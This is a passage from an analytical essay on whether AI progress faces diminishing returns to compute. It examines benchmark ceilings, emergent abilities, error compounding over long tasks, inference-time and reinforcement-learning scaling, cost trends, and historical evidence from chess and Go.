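In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) plots MMLU-Pro scores against training compute and fits an S-curve that levels off near 95%. He reports that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 to 2 percentage points. From this plateau, he concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI.

This inference is flawed because no score can pass 100%, so every curve of this kind has to flatten, however fast the models improve. A model that makes 30% fewer mistakes with every tenfold increase in compute gains 12 points from the next increase if it starts at 60%, but only 1.5 points if it starts at 95%. The gain of 1 to 2 points that Shukla found could therefore occur without any slowdown in the model's improvement.

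His own figures show faster improvement than this. The curve reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ FLOP, where it gains 12 points per tenfold increase. The gain falls to 3 points at 10²⁶ and below 1 at 10²⁷. Adding up these slopes takes the score from 90% to almost 97% in the first tenfold step, which means that two-thirds of the remaining mistakes disappear. (The slopes also add up to a ceiling of about 99%, although Shukla puts it near 95%.)

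The curve is weak evidence in any case. Shukla fitted it to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and two points cannot test the shape of a curve. He tried three other formulas and found that they agreed at high compute, but all three are also growth curves that level off. He treats a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI, but the best models of 2025 had already roughly reached that score on his chart. That is surely too low a bar for AGI, so the test was too easy to show much about ability beyond that level. None of this proves that ability keeps growing once a score flattens, and researchers need a harder test to find out whether it does.

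A score that stays flat near the bottom of the scale looks more worrying, because it has plenty of room to rise. In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) claims to have found this pattern in tasks that depend on knowledge. He tested seven OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and five Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion. On 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, accuracy stayed at 19 to 20% at every size, below the 25% expected from guessing, even though loss on the same questions fell by 31%. On plain arithmetic, by contrast, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%. Marín concludes that enlarging these models beyond 1 or 2 billion parameters hardly helps on tasks that depend on knowledge.

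These models were too small to show a ceiling. In results published in 2022, models with up to about 10 billion parameters scored no better than guessing on MMLU, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better, so Marín's experiments stop at roughly the size where scores begin to rise. He ran them in January 2024 and says they may not apply to newer designs. In a second experiment, two of the same OPT models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU before he altered anything, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 20%.

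Zhang and colleagues' later and much larger collection suggests the opposite, that knowledge needs scale more than mathematical skill does. In it, MMLU-Pro is the test on which bigger models keep a clear advantage, while small ones have nearly caught up in mathematics.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) started a long argument about whether abilities arrive without warning. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ FLOP.

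Results on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, bear directly on whether more compute can replace new ideas. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the design or the training objective was at fault, and suggested training a model of comparable size with a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with broadly the same design as GPT-3, but only in its largest version, which had 540 billion parameters and took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

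In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a simpler explanation for the jumps, that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right independently with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%.

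Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full marks if the model ranks the correct option highest and none otherwise. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. Asking many more questions showed that even the small models were slightly better than chance. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on six emergent tasks was falling while the scores were still near the bottom, but they thought strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation of emergence.

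Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can reward answers that are far off. For example, the sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Some sudden jumps in ability also appear under gentler scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models through training and scored them on exam questions by the probability they gave to the correct answer, which is a continuous measure. Their scores still rose sharply only after the loss had dropped below a certain level.

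Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, explain how both camps could be partly right. At each size, they trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, and the split remained under a continuous measure of error. The share of networks that succeeded rose gradually with size. Developers usually train only one model at each size, so their charts can show a sudden jump when a model happens to land in the successful group.

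The researchers found a similar split in a real language model. They reset the last layers of a 500-million-parameter model to random values 80 times and retrained each copy on news text with 10% MMLU questions mixed in. Some copies scored near zero and others 25% or more. The copies near zero had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so their scores were a poor measure of what they knew. With 1.5 billion parameters, every copy scored roughly at the level of guessing or better.

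The jumps are also hard to find across many models. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) that covered more than 5,700 models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The dispute has mostly narrowed. Strict scoring explains many of the early examples, some jumps are real for an individual model, and the odds of a jump seem to change gradually with scale. A forecaster can't safely treat a score near zero as a permanent inability, but a jump in one model is also poor evidence that the next larger model will show another.

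### When small gains compound

The scoring rule that made five-token answers look sudden matters much more for long tasks. If a model completes each step of a task with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. It has even odds of finishing when pᵗ is one half, which gives a length of

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

or roughly 0.69 divided by the chance of an error at each step.

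| Success at each step | Steps completed with even odds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to its score on a test of single steps, but it makes the chain of steps the model can feasibly complete ten times as long. This is the central argument of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If people pay for finished tasks, and longer tasks are worth more, progress could appear to stall on a test of short questions while models are becoming much more useful.

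The argument is correct, but it does not imply increasing returns to compute. The chain length H is inversely proportional to the error rate, so if error follows a power law in compute, H follows one with an exponent of the same size. If errors per step fell as fast as reducible loss does in the Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute would make the chain only 1.4 times as long. Errors on the steps of a task could well fall faster than average loss, but confirming that would require measurement.

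Sinha and colleagues tested models' endurance on a simple task. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the list. Almost all the models, which had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink, although the researchers tested too few sizes to fit a law.

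Accuracy also fell as the task went on, contrary to the simple formula. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers. With a perfect record, the largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made. A language model learns to continue a text in the way it has been going, and the most plausible continuation of a text full of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Making the models bigger did not fix this.

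Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have the problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also do far more additions in a single turn. When the researchers named many words at once, large models that answered directly failed beyond about six additions, while GPT-5, the best of the reasoning models, managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. The solution thus came from a change in training and extra computation at the time of use, not from the longer main training run that the scaling laws describe.

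The formula assumes that every step carries the same independent risk of error and that the model never recovers from a mistake. These assumptions don't hold in real tasks. The formula overestimates the chance of success when earlier mistakes cause later ones, and it can greatly underestimate that chance when the model checks its work. For example, a model that errs on 1% of steps but catches and fixes 90% of its errors performs like one that errs on 0.1%.

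Steps also differ in difficulty, which matters most for a weak general system. Suppose one step in 200 requires something the model cannot do, such as noticing that the whole plan rests on a false assumption. Even if the model did every other step perfectly, it would have only a 50% chance of completing about 138 steps in a row. More compute would then help only if it also gave the model the missing ability. Sinha and colleagues deliberately left such steps out of their task, and they say that improvement on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

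### One history on two scales

Two widely used measures of real progress show how much the choice of scale matters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates models' 50% time horizons on a set of mostly software tasks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, which makes it possible to compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks.

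*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Between the two models, the horizon became about 60 times as long, while Epoch's index rose from about 126 to 150.

The yearly rates show the same contrast. METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, a 17-fold increase each year. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index had climbed by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Two years at these rates would multiply the horizon by almost 300 and add 30 points to the index. On an ordinary chart, the horizon would curve sharply upward while the index rose in a straight line. Both describe much the same models, and the results are consistent because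 the index behaves roughly like the logarithm of the horizon.

Neither scale is the correct measure of general ability. Task length is a sensible unit for an employer who wants to hand over whole projects, but it covers a narrow range of work. Points on the index have no natural size, like Elo ratings in chess, so a steady gain of 15 points a year does not mean that the models' usefulness grows by the same amount each year. Progress looks dramatic on the task-length scale and orderly on the index, so people can quote whichever suits their argument.

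Both measures also plot progress against time rather than against compute. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, developers enlarged their training runs, but they also found better algorithms, collected better data and trained models to reason. Either growing compute or steady improvement in methods could therefore have produced both trends.

A rough calculation suggests that larger training runs were not the only cause of the growth in time horizons. Ord cites an estimate that training compute grew about fourfold a year. If errors per step had fallen only as fast as Chinchilla's reducible loss, that growth would have lengthened the tasks AI can complete by about 24% a year. METR's figure is a 17-fold increase a year. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives a slower doubling time of roughly four months, which is still an eightfold increase a year. Either the errors that spoil long tasks fall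 much faster with compute than average loss does, or most of the growth in time horizons came from something other than larger training runs.

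## Spending compute on longer thinking and reinforcement learning

Since about 2024, developers have put growing amounts of compute into reinforcement learning and into letting finished models think for longer. Both could help explain why time horizons grew so much faster than larger training runs would suggest.

Longer thinking fits the strictest reading of "compute alone", because the model's parameters stay the same.

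### How a fixed model can use more compute

The most common method is to let the model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so if it answers immediately, it can only use the computation for a few tokens. To find 17 × 24, for example, it can first write "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68". Those results become part of the text it reads next, so it only has to add them.

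The owner can also have the model attempt the same problem many times. Models pick each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. The owner can then take the most common answer, or use a checker that tests each answer and keeps one that passes. For example, programmers can run code against a set of tests, and proof software can verify a proof written in a formal language.

With a perfect checker, the chance of success is easy to calculate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of getting at least one right answer is

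1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that is right one time in a hundred looks useless on a single attempt, but with a thousand attempts and a checker to identify a correct answer, it is almost certain to succeed. If it is right one time in ten thousand, the same thousand attempts fail about nine times out of ten. If it never produces the right answer, more attempts won't help, and Vinge presumably thought this was true of the dog in his example.

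An average success rate can hide many problems that a model has almost no chance of solving. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter model on a set of reasoning problems called BoxNet, where 3.8% of its single attempts were right. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the model solved 34% of them. It would have solved practically all of them if every problem had been equally hard. Its average therefore came from about a third of the problems, and it had almost no chance on the others.

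Taking a vote among a model's answers requires no checker, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and its other answers vary widely, a large enough vote will pick the right answer. But if it also gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a larger vote makes that answer more likely to win. With a perfect checker, ten attempts would produce the right answer 97% of the time.

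Real checkers make mistakes, and these matter most when right answers are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is right, and the checker passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it passes 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so about nine in ten of the answers that pass are wrong. More attempts do not improve this ratio. A weak general system would often be in this position, because most tasks do not come with a set of tests, and a system that does a task badly is often bad at checking the results.

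### The first results, in 2024

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) showed that a model can solve many more problems when given repeated attempts. On a benchmark of real software bugs, an open model fixed 16% with one attempt per bug. With 250 attempts per bug, it fixed 56% at least once, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. The bugs came with tests that identified the successful attempts. In areas without an automatic checker, selecting answers by voting or with learned graders stopped giving better results after a few hundred attempts.

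In the same year, Snell and colleagues compared longer thinking with a bigger model, using equal total compute. On problems that the small model sometimes solved without extra thinking, the extra thinking let it beat a model 14 times its size. On the hardest problems, extra thinking helped very little, and training a larger model was a better use of the compute.

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length, with two charts of its scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students. One chart showed the score rising as the finished model thought for longer. Ord read the chart as showing that 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. He found similar slopes for several other models and tests, although some scores levelled off earlier.

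These returns are logarithmic, with each tenfold increase adding about 30 points until the score nears the top of the scale. This is encouraging for the prospects of a weak system, because o1 improved without any change to its parameters. But reinforcement learning had already taught o1 to use long chains of thought. Ord estimates that this training let the model use chains about 30 times as long, and that the longer chains improved performance much more than the training did at any fixed length. A weak system without such training might gain little from extra time.

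### Can a weaker model catch up with a stronger one?

Two papers from September 2026 bear on this question, though neither tests it directly. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) measures how well reasoning models of different sizes perform as problems get longer. The five models tested have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and all were trained to imitate the reasoning of a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and finding an item in a list. The lists and strings had 2 to 500 items.

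At every model size, the chance of success fell roughly exponentially with the length of the problem. In simplified form, leaving out lucky guesses, the formula is

p(n) = e^(−n/ν)

where n is the number of items and ν is the length at which the success rate has fallen to about 37%. On addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6, so size helped, but with diminishing returns. Larger models did not reach their correct answers in fewer tokens.

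Laber and colleagues did not set how long each model thought, so they did not find out whether extra attempts would close the gap. Their figures allow a rough calculation if we assume that the simplified formula is exact, attempts are independent, a perfect checker is available, and the smallest and largest models produce equally long answers. An attempt by the smallest model then takes about 1/47 as much compute as one by the largest, because it has 1/47 of the parameters.

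| Numbers to add | Smallest model, one attempt | Largest model, one attempt | Attempts the smallest needs to draw level | Cost compared with one attempt by the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 87% | 13 | 0.3 times |
| 100 | 2.3% | 76% | 62 | 1.3 times |
| 200 | 0.05% | 58% | about 1,700 | 36 times |
| 400 | 0.00003% | 33% | about 1.5 million | 33,000 times |

With 50 numbers, the small model uses less compute than the large one. With 100 the two use about the same amount, and beyond that the small model quickly becomes impractical. Doubling the length of the list squares the chance of success, which cuts it by a much larger factor for a model that is usually wrong than for one that is usually right. Snell and colleagues found much the same with real mathematics problems. More compute lets a weaker model catch up on problems it can nearly do already, but the amount required rises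 steeply as the problems get harder.

Most work, however, is very unlike adding up numbers. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 71 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, proving theorems and building software. Models worked on each task for hours, ran their own code and received feedback. As the time allowed grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3, the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 out of 100. But the share of models making some progress on a typical task fell from 83% in the first interval measured to 48% in the last.

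Their fitted curve has a convenient form. If the odds of a score are the score divided by what is missing from 100%, then

odds after time t = starting odds × (t / t₀)^κ

where t₀ is the time of the first measurement and κ is a number that depends on the model and the kind of task. The rise in average scores corresponds to a κ of very roughly 0.25 to 0.3. Ord's reading of the o1 chart corresponds to 0.6, so returns on these long tasks were worse than on a mathematics exam.

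Suppose a weak model starts with a score of 20% and a strong one with 50%. The weak model needs about 10 times as long to reach 50% if its κ is 0.6, and about 100 times as long if its κ is 0.3. If both models keep working for the same time, the weak one catches up only if its κ is higher than the strong one's.

Zheng and colleagues found that κ does vary between models, and that a model's starting score does not determine it. On formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started at similar scores and then drew apart. On one group of engineering tasks, three of the four models had made at least 91% of their later gains by the time they had used 60% of their budget, while GLM 5.2 had made 72%. The ability to use extra time therefore seems to be partly separate from the ability to start well. In software engineering, for instance, models that did well on tests of scientific reasoning tended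 to keep improving for longer. (With only five models in each category, this is weak evidence.)

The curve also assumes that every model would eventually approach 100% given enough time, but the measurements cannot confirm this because they cover only a five- or sixfold range of time. Many runs had little left to gain within that range. Zheng and colleagues tested a rule for stopping runs that no longer looked worth continuing. The rule saved about a third of the time and lost only 2% to 3% of the score.

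### How reinforcement learning uses compute

Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so it counts as "compute alone" only on the looser reading. In the usual setup, the training program gives the model a problem and collects several attempts, often 16, which a checker scores. The program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. It repeats this for many thousands of problems.

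If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore has the same weakness as repeated attempts. A model with a 0.01% chance of solving a problem would succeed in only about one of every 600 groups of 16 attempts.

Reinforcement learning also teaches a model less per unit of compute than training on text does. Training on text gives the model feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning may give it a single score after thousands of tokens. Ord estimates that training on text provides more than 10,000 times as much information per operation.

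Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Cheng and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, especially in mathematics, the trained model did better on its first attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts than the original model. The training had made good answers more frequent but lost some rare ones. On BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, first-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

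Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in the model's answers before and after training. Across 16 answers to the same question, the average number of different strategies fell from 3.2 to 2.7. Yet in about 13% of answers, the trained model used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 answers to that question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the strategy was new, because a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time would be absent from nearly half of such samples. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that a change in how often a model uses its existing strategies could explain both gains and losses.

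Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is more favourable to reinforcement learning. It argues that this training has enabled models to do tasks they could not have done before with any amount of inference compute, including many of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. This is plausible for long tasks, where a small gain in reliability at each step can look much like a new ability.

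### What reinforcement learning returns

OpenAI's other o1 chart showed the same exam score rising with the amount of reinforcement learning. Ord noticed that this line was only about half as steep as the one for inference. A hundredfold increase in training compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times the compute. By this reading, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves the score as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. OpenAI's later training curve for o3, its next reasoning model, fits this fairly well, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

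Ord then compared this with training on text. Earlier estimates suggested that using 100 times the training compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times the inference compute. If so, compute for reinforcement learning would have to grow about a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation. This figure comes from multiplying two rough estimates, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor.

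Scaling up reinforcement learning was worthwhile at first despite these returns, because it started with so little compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as the main training run, making it ten times larger raises the total by only about 9%. Once it uses as much as the main run, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as the main run. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning for that model already used about as much compute as the main run.

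Much better data on the shape of the curve come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their experiments used over 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip), and the longest run took 100,000. They described the share of problems solved, R, with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of fits, B was about 2 for the best method. At that value, the model makes 90% of its possible gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times C_mid, so compute beyond that adds almost nothing.

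In the longest run, a curve fitted to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted results over the next 50,000. The main 8-billion-parameter model had a ceiling of about 61% on held-out mathematics problems. This is well below 100%, so the curve cannot have flattened simply because few unsolved problems remained.

The ceiling depended on the method, though. In one comparison, doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing chains of thought of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but also raised the ceiling. A larger model raised it too, and passed the smaller model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The owner of a weak system would therefore achieve more by also using the hardware for a larger model and longer reasoning than by using it all for more reinforcement learning.

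It is hard to know where a given model is on the S-curve, because the middle of the curve's rise looks almost exactly like logarithmic returns, which have no ceiling. Cheng and colleagues fitted both curves to two training runs, then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute. The results stayed closer to the logarithmic curve when they trained only on mathematics, but flattened as the S-curve predicted when they added programming problems. Cheng and colleagues also mention that Meta reported logarithmic gains in training scores for its 2026 model Muse Spark, but a company could see such gains and still be close to a ceiling.

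### How reliable is Ord's estimate?

In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning improves models largely by letting them use longer chains of thought, and that more inference is often the more efficient way to improve results on tasks a model can already do. It doubts the factor of 10,000 because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to work from the spacing of a few points. The slope could also depend on details that nobody outside OpenAI knows.

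Epoch AI adds that better methods can produce much larger gains from each increase in compute. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their best method gained more than twice as much as a widely used older one, although at a far smaller scale than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning early on, when it was a small part of total costs.

These are good reasons not to treat 10,000 as a constant. They give less support to the idea that hardware alone could improve a weak system, because the steeper curve came from people finding better training methods. Without new methods, Ord's estimate of poor returns might be about right. His estimate is also based mainly on one mathematics exam, and returns on other kinds of work could be better or worse.

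### Whether the gains are worth their cost

Developers can spread the cost of training over every user, but they pay for inference with every use. Ord therefore thinks it matters a great deal that recent progress has relied on longer chains of thought. If a model needs 30 times as many tokens to reach its headline score, everyone who wants that performance must pay about 30 times as much. He also argues that extra inference gives a model more time rather than more intelligence.

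In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI argued that the burden is temporary because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about three in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

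Epoch AI admits that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend. Developers often make cheap models by training them to imitate expensive ones, and the copies tend to do better on benchmarks than in less familiar situations. Models below a certain size may also be unable to do general work well, whatever they imitate.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found evidence for both sides. They collected the prices of running benchmarks on past and current models and confirmed that the price of a given score had fallen remarkably fast. But much of the progress at the top had required more expensive models, so the price of getting the best available performance may still rise each year.

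A higher cost per job is not necessarily a bad sign either, because, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out, bigger jobs take more compute. Suppose an AI does a one-hour job for $5 when a person would charge $50, and a later model does a ten-hour job for $50 when a person would charge $500. The cost per job has risen tenfold, but the AI still costs a tenth as much as the person. Ord's worry would apply if the ten-hour job cost $300, because further increases like that would make the AI more expensive than a human worker.

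Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the harmless kind, but its charts illustrate the idea with invented data. One could test this by comparing growth in cost per task with growth in task length. If cost doubles faster than length, models are becoming more expensive relative to people. Ord has argued that much of the growth in time horizons came from higher spending. Epoch AI objects that he analyzed only models that were the best available at release, and so missed how much cheaper the same performance later became.

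The best models could still become more expensive to use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warns that demand for long tasks, which take up a lot of hardware, may soon exceed supply. Higher prices would then push everyday users to smaller models.

Ord has the stronger argument if the model stays fixed. The saving on FrontierMath came from replacing o4-mini with a better model, so someone who kept o4-mini would have missed most of it. Cheaper chips and more efficient software for running models would still have helped, but they probably would not cut costs tenfold a year on their own.

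### The forecast for 2027

In a 2026 discussion of his essays, Ord predicted that AI progress would slow noticeably from 2027 onwards, and perhaps slightly in 2026. He thought companies could make reinforcement learning about ten times larger before it matched the main training run in size, and perhaps ten times larger again, after which every further increase would be very expensive. He did not expect progress to stop, but suggested that scaling might matter about half as much as before.

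The forecast cannot be tested until 2027. Results from late 2026 show no obvious stall. Mollick called Fable 5.2 almost AGI, and mathematicians are examining a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. However, Ord expected little slowing by then.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times as much. Ord estimates that putting a 90-fold increase in compute entirely into reinforcement learning would improve a model about as much as letting it think ten times as long.

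Benchmark records alone may not show whether Ord was right. He expects scores to keep rising for a while on tests that ignore cost, because companies can spend more on each answer. He also notes that reinforcement learning mainly improves the skills that companies can check automatically and choose to train, so benchmarks may now overstate progress on other skills. A better test would compare the best models of 2026 and 2027 at the same cost per task and include work that has no automatic checker.

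## Checking the pattern against chess, Go and animal brains

Ord's forecast can't be tested until 2027, but chess and Go programs have already gone from about the level of a beginner to beating everyone. Nobody knows how capable today's language models will become, so a curve can fit all their results so far and still mislead a forecaster. Good records survive of the hardware that many of the chess and Go programs used, so a forecaster can check what diminishing returns looked like along the way, and whether they were a good reason to expect machines to stop short of people.

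### Five fields and their computers

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected such records for five fields. For chess they used programs from 1957 to 2019 and measured computing power in positions examined per second. They took playing strength from games against people until 2006 and from computer championships after that. For Go they used games between programs and people since 1990. In every field they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

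| Field | Data | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 results | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 results | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather | US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | error falls by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 entries in a prediction contest | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
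| Oil exploration | BP's offshore exploratory wells | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

These returns are logarithmic. In chess, this is because a program looks ahead through the possible moves and replies, and each extra turn multiplies the number of positions it must check. If each player has ten options per turn, looking four turns ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means checking a million. Ten times the computing power therefore lets the program look one turn further ahead, however far it could already look.

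The evidence for protein folding and oil is much weaker than for the games. About 200 papers on protein folding yielded only five entries with usable data on computing power. For oil, the researchers planned to study four companies but dropped all except BP because the data were too sparse or unreliable. The BP figure also depends on a correction for easy oil running out, which lowered the estimated success rate by 14 percentage points a year. BP's computers became about 200,000 times as powerful in two decades, so the fitted line implies that the added computing power raised the success rate by more than 220 percentage points while depletion lowered it by even more. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the regression probably failed to separate the two trends.

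### What 242 Elo points mean

The Elo system gives each player a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. With a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half, a player who is d points ahead has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 242 this is 80%, so a chess program with ten times the computing power of its rival should score about 80% against it. A third program with ten times as much again should score 80% against the second and 94% against the first. Each new program needs ten times the computing power of the previous one to beat it by the same margin.

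According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882, Magnus Carlsen's 2014 record. That gap of roughly 2,000 points corresponds to a little over eight tenfold increases in computing power, or a few hundred million times as much. An average player is rated about 1,500 and a professional about 2,200, a gap of just under three tenfold increases, or about 800 times the computing power. This smaller gap is probably the better comparison for a weak general system that has to reach expert level.

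The computing power of chess programs grew about a hundred million times in the six decades after 1957, when a factor of several hundred million would have sounded hopeless. Algorithms improved too. With computing power growing 38% a year, the fitted line gives a gain of 34 Elo points a year, and the programs actually gained 38 points. Machines passed humans despite logarithmic returns because the hardware grew exponentially.

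The IBM engineers who built Deep Blue used the pattern to work out what hardware they would need to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. They estimated that each tenfold increase in speed would raise the machine's rating by 200 points. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and beat Kasparov in a match in 1997. By 2006 the best chess program had a higher rating than any human had ever reached.

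In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, in 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. They put AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, at 5,135 points, while the best human had 3,800.

Elo ratings also make the returns look smaller than odds do. An expected score of 80% means odds of four to one, and 94% means odds of about sixteen to one. Every tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the odds by four, so the odds follow a power law in computing power with an exponent of about 0.6. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports the same relation in two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of measure can determine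 whether a developer with a fixed budget catches up with one whose spending grows exponentially, as long as both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The first developer eventually catches up on any measure with a maximum, such as a test score, but the gap can last forever on an unbounded measure such as playing strength.

### Two rising lines

The 88% for chess is a correlation between computing power and playing strength, which both rose for sixty years. Anything else that rose steadily would correlate with playing strength too. Suppose better software had added 15 Elo points a year regardless of the hardware. Computing power grew tenfold about every seven years, so the regression would wrongly attribute roughly 105 points per tenfold increase to hardware. Thompson and colleagues attribute only the remaining 12% to other causes such as better algorithms, but the regression cannot separate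 those causes from hardware. A direct test, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, attributes only 30% to 50% of the progress in chess to computing power.

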